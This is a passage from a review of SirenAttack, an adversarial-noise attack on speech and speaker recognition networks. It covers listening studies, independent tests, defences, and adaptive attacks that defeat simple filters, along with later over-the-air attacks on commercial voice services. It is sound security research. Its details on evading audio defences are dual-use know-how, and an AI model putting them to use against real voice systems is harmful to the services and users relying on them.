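For the listening study, Du and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers aged 18 to 40 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person heard 20 clean and 20 altered clips of single words and could replay them as often as they liked. For each clip, they picked which of ten words they had heard and rated whether anything sounded abnormal. If they reported noise, they also said whether they thought it came from their device, the recording or somewhere else.

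Listeners identified 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, so the attack evidently did not cause most of their mistakes. This comparison makes the study more informative than the one by Alzantot and colleagues, whose listeners heard only altered clips. The listeners chose from a list of ten words, which made the task easier because they could pick the closest option when unsure.

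According to Du and colleagues, listeners never mistook an altered clip for the attacker's word. This is surprising if the researchers counted every answer. Two hundred people gave 4,000 answers about altered clips, and 320 (8%) were wrong. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine other words, about 36 would have matched the attacker's word. The researchers may have counted only the most common answer for each clip.

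Du and colleagues report that 49% of listeners noticed noise in the altered clips, with 38.5% calling them "a little noisy" and 10.5% calling them "noisy". Only 7% thought the noise came from the recording itself, which the researchers take as evidence that the attack is stealthy. They have a point, since someone who blames a poor loudspeaker is unlikely to suspect an attack. But the noise ratings contradict the abstract's claim that people can't distinguish the altered clips from the originals.

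The paper gives no noise ratings for the clean clips, so it is unclear how much of the 49% is due to the attack. In a stricter study, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), 6% of listeners heard noise in clean clips, compared with 83% for clips altered by the quieter of two attacks. Listeners who heard the clean and altered versions together picked out the original 89% of the time. Those attacks had to survive simulated playback in a room, so their noise levels are a poor guide to SirenAttack's, but the side-by-side comparison directly tests whether people can tell two clips apart. The listening tests for *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) also included direct comparisons, in which volunteers chose which of two altered music clips sounded more like the original.

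The choice of clips also favoured SirenAttack. They came from the attack on the small CNN, which had an average SNR of 22.36 dB, the highest of the seven networks for spoken words. Relative to the signal, the noise had almost seven times as much power for DPN-92 as for the small CNN, and more than twice as much for the Common Voice clips that fooled DeepSpeech. The study therefore shows that people still understand single words with some of the faintest noise SirenAttack produced. Du and colleagues did not test whether listeners would understand the noisier words or accept the altered sentences as normal speech.

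## Independent tests, defences and later audio attacks

The researchers who developed FAKEBOB, another attack on speaker recognition, have tested particle swarms twice. In 2019, *Who is Real Bob?* compared FAKEBOB with a swarm similar to SirenAttack's. In 2022, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* introduced SpeakerGuard, a platform for testing attacks and defences, and tested SirenAttack on it. Five of the seven authors worked on both papers, and none of them worked on SirenAttack. The tests are therefore independent of Du and colleagues but not of each other. The testers also had a competing method.

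### A particle swarm against FAKEBOB

The particle swarm search in *Who is Real Bob?* followed a method that Sharif and colleagues had used in 2016 to fool face recognition. It used 50 particles, up to 35 runs of 30 iterations each, and the same weights as SirenAttack. The target system came from Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, and performed open-set identification, so the wanted speaker's score had to be the highest and also pass a threshold.

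The swarm succeeded in 33% of attempts and FAKEBOB in 99%. The result depended heavily on the score that the unaltered recording already received for the wanted speaker:

| Starting score | FAKEBOB | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 96.3% | 0% |
| −0.5 to 0 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 17.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 100% | 60.0% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 94.1% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with about 100 attempts, with 17 to 27 in each group, so the swarm's lead in the last row is probably a difference of one clip. In the row above, the swarm's successful attempts took 92 minutes on average, compared with 6 minutes for FAKEBOB.

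A likely reason for the gap is that FAKEBOB combines the scores of many randomly altered copies to estimate the best direction, while a swarm relies mostly on the positions that have scored best. When the starting voice is far from the threshold, random noise barely changes the score, and the best position found so far is a poor guide to where to search next.

This swarm could make at most 52,500 queries, less than a quarter of SirenAttack's limit. But its successful attempts took an average of 136 of the 1,050 allowed iterations, so most of the failed attempts would probably not have succeeded with a higher limit.

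### SirenAttack on two speaker recognisers

The SpeakerGuard study ran SirenAttack with its published settings for the number of particles, iterations and runs. The study's first target was again a Kaldi system, which uses a statistical model of voices instead of a neural network. The researchers enrolled ten speakers and tested 100 recordings of each. Without an attack, the system identified the speaker correctly in 99.8% of the recordings. SirenAttack reduced this to 18.7% and FAKEBOB reduced it to 19.8%. The noise added by the two attacks was almost equally faint.

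SirenAttack did much better here than the similar swarm attack had done in 2019 because the task was easier. The attack was untargeted, so it succeeded if the system chose any of nine wrong speakers, and it had no threshold to pass. The near tie with FAKEBOB also makes SirenAttack look better than it was, because SirenAttack could use 225,000 queries and FAKEBOB only about 10,000 (200 iterations with 50 altered copies in each).

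With full knowledge of the system, an attack using repeated gradient steps was stronger than SirenAttack and reduced the system's accuracy to zero. A version using a single gradient step was weaker than SirenAttack, leaving accuracy at 42.3%.

The second target was AudioNet, a neural network that distinguishes 251 speakers. SirenAttack reduced its accuracy from 99.06% to 0.38%. This is good independent evidence that the method can make a neural network misidentify speakers, but not that it lets an attacker choose which speaker the network identifies.

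In these tests, the noise could change each audio sample by at most 0.002 of full scale, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale. If Du and colleagues used the 16-bit scale in the original experiments, their limit of 800 was about twelve times as high. SirenAttack can therefore work with much fainter noise than they allowed, at least when any wrong answer counts as success.

### The defences that Du and colleagues tried

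Du and colleagues tested three defences, including adversarial training and a moving average. In adversarial training, engineers add altered clips with the correct labels to the training data. A moving average replaces each audio sample with the average of its neighbours, which blurs rapid fluctuations. The table compares the attack's success rate in the main experiments with its success rate against these two defences.

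| Task and network | Main experiments | Adversarial training | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words, small CNN | 95.25% | 17.90% | 20.60% |
| Synthesized commands, VGG19 | 93.75% | 23.30% | 4.90% |
| Speakers, ResNet18 | 99.45% | 20.50% | 28.50% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean clips by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers ran a new attack against each retrained network or reused clips made for the original. If they reused clips, the test measured transfer between two networks, and a new attack might have succeeded far more often.

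The third defence was downsampling, which keeps fewer audio samples per second and so discards the highest frequencies. At 80% of the original rate, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time. But the researchers counted an attack as blocked whenever the label differed from the attacker's target, even if the label was still wrong. If noise turned "yes" into "no" and downsampling then turned it into "go", they counted that as a success for the defence.

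The paper does not report accuracy on clean clips with either filter, so it is unknown how much the filters would worsen recognition for ordinary users. The attack was also not designed to evade the filters. An attacker who knew about them could have searched for noise that survived them.

### Why simple filters undo the attack

The SpeakerGuard study tested 22 ways of processing audio before recognition, using the Kaldi system. Seven were simple filters, including downsampling and the moving average, and another seven were compression formats such as MP3. The other eight were versions of the researchers' own method, feature compression, which groups similar frames of a recording and replaces each group with its average.

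All 22 defences helped against SirenAttack clips made without knowledge of the defence. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to between 66.8%, with downsampling, and 95.1%. This measure is stricter than the one Du and colleagues used for downsampling, because the system had to identify the correct speaker. Downsampling also reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 99.8% to 91.8%.

SirenAttack's clips are fragile because the attack stops as soon as the output changes. On average, the wrong speaker's score led by only 0.10, which a small disturbance can reverse, compared with about 46 for an attack using ten gradient steps. One type of MP3 compression restored accuracy to 90.5% on SirenAttack's clips but left it at zero on those from the gradient attack.

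The noise in the two sets of clips was about equally loud, so the difference is in how far each attack pushed the scores. The high recovery rates therefore reflect SirenAttack's stopping rule as much as the strength of the filters.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it faces. SirenAttack is easy to adapt because its search needs no gradients and can score each clip after the filter has processed it. With the noise bound at 0.002, adapting the attack did not help against four of the simple filters, which the SpeakerGuard study attributes to the low bound. The researchers then raised the bound to 0.02, close to the one Du and colleagues appear to have used. The table shows the system's accuracy at the higher bound.

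| Filter | Attack ignores the filter | Attack adapts to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 42.9% | 0% |
| Downsampling | 53.3% | 0% |
| Removing high frequencies | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Removing high and low frequencies | 48.0% | 16.3% |

The two filters that Du and colleagues proposed failed completely. SirenAttack could defeat them without any new technique, so the original results are little evidence that the filters protect against an informed attacker.

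Randomised defences held up better. If a system adds new random noise to every recording, the same clip gets a different score each time, so the swarm can't reliably identify the best particle. Feature compression has a similar effect because its grouping starts from randomly chosen frames.

Attackers with access to gradients overcame this randomness by averaging over many random draws. A particle swarm attack could also repeat each query and average the scores, but repeating each query 50 times would raise SirenAttack's limit from 225,000 queries to more than 11 million.

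MP3 and AAC compression with a variable bit rate also resisted the adaptive swarm attack. As the bit rate changes, small alterations to a clip can change the score abruptly, which makes the search unstable. But gradient attacks bypassed this defence by treating the compression as if it left the audio unchanged.

Adversarial training did well in a harder test than the original one. The researchers retrained AudioNet on clips from a gradient attack, then ran SirenAttack against the retrained network. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.38% to 86.73%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 99.06% to 95.67%. Du and colleagues had worried that defenders would need to know the attack and collect many of its clips, but in this test clips from a different attack were enough.

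Combining adversarial training with feature compression raised accuracy under SirenAttack to 97.42%. Against the strongest gradient attack the researchers tuned, the combined defence reached only 60.62% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training did not help against Kenansville, an attack that removes quiet components of speech instead of searching for noise to add. Accuracy under that attack was 0.03% both before and after retraining, while feature compression raised it to 39.94%. A defence that stops SirenAttack may therefore fail against other attacks.

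### How surveys classify the attack

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reviews attacks on speech and speaker recognition. Its title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for computer security surveys. Its tables list 18 attacks but not SirenAttack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses nine attacks and also omits SirenAttack. Another survey, *SoK* (2021), excludes speaker verification, so it covers only part of what SirenAttack does.

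Abdullah and colleagues separate optimization attacks, which search for a clip that produces the output the attacker wants, from signal-processing attacks, which exploit differences between human hearing and the way a system extracts features from sound. SirenAttack is an optimization attack. Its white-box version is "direct" because it uses the model's gradients, and its black-box version is closest to the "indirect" attacks, which query the model repeatedly.

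The label "black-box" is less certain. The survey classes Taori and colleagues' attack as grey-box because it needs the model's probabilities, and by the same reasoning SirenAttack's attack on classifiers would be grey-box too. But the survey is inconsistent, because it lists Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm as a black-box attack that uses only labels, although that attack also needs a score for each label.

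According to Abdullah and colleagues, indirect attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries per clip. They consider signal-processing attacks more promising because they need fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds. Abdullah was the lead author of both signal-processing attacks in their tables. Neither attack could produce a chosen output while keeping the speech clean, as SirenAttack attempts to do.

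In the survey's transfer tests, clips from gradient-based attacks almost never fooled a second model, even when the two models had the same design, training data, settings and random seed. The researchers attribute this to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training.

This makes SirenAttack's transfer rates of 10% to 40% harder to accept without a count of the mistakes the services ordinarily make. But the survey's conclusion is too broad if it is meant to include speaker recognition. In *Who is Real Bob?*, 34% to 68% of FAKEBOB's clips transferred to other speaker recognisers, except when the target was Microsoft Azure's speaker verification.

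### One noise for many recordings

Because SirenAttack has to find new noise for every recording, Du and colleagues suggested looking for universal noise that would work on many recordings, like the noise other researchers had found for images. An attacker could prepare it in advance and add it to new speech immediately.

Lan and colleagues describe three such attacks on speaker recognition. One used a neural network to generate noise against SincNet, a speaker identification model. It succeeded about 97% of the time, whether or not the attacker chose which speaker the model would identify. The signal-to-noise ratio was above 44 dB, so the noise was far fainter than SirenAttack's. The attacker needed partial knowledge of the model, and the researchers did not play the clips through a loudspeaker.

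AdvPulse, published in 2020, targeted live speech. Its noise lasts less than a second and works at any point in an utterance, so the attacker does not have to time it to the speaker's words. The attack succeeded 96.9% of the time and worked at distances of up to three metres. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model.

### Playing the audio through the air

Faint noise can lose its effect when played through the air because the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the sound. The third universal attack that Lan and colleagues describe failed when its developers first tested it this way. The developers then assumed that the attacker knew the room's layout and allowed for its echoes when creating the noise. The success rate reached 90.19%, but the signal-to-noise ratio was only 9.42 dB.

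AdvPulse's ratio was lower still, at 8.3 dB, so the noise had about 15% of the signal's power. SirenAttack's averages in the speaker recognition tests were between 15 and 23 dB. These figures suggest that attacks often need more audible noise to work when played aloud.

Liveness detection, which checks whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker, can also catch attacks that are played aloud. Abdullah and colleagues single out a method from a 2018 paper that one of them co-wrote, because it works at up to five metres and withstands an attacker who knows about it. Liveness detection cannot protect a service that accepts uploaded audio files, the setting in which Du and colleagues tested SirenAttack.

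### Services that return only text

Yuxuan Chen and colleagues published Devil's Whisper in 2020. It attacked commercial services using only their transcriptions, which SirenAttack's search cannot do. Abdullah and colleagues list it as a targeted attack on whole sentences that needs about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. It also worked through the air at distances from 5 centimetres to 2 metres.

The survey classifies Devil's Whisper as a direct attack, meaning it uses gradients. Commercial services don't reveal their gradients, so the ones used must come from a model the attacker controls. Devil's Whisper therefore relied on transfer, like the attack by Du and colleagues, but it targeted full commands instead of single words.

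Occam, a 2021 attack by Zheng and colleagues, also targeted commercial speech platforms while using very little information from them. The SpeakerGuard study did not test Occam because its code was not public and would have been difficult to reproduce.

*ALIF*, the 2024 attack on online speech services, uses a particle swarm to change a numerical representation of the linguistic content instead of individual audio samples, then turns the result into sound. It adds white noise to the audio before submitting it, so that the search favours commands that can withstand interference during playback.
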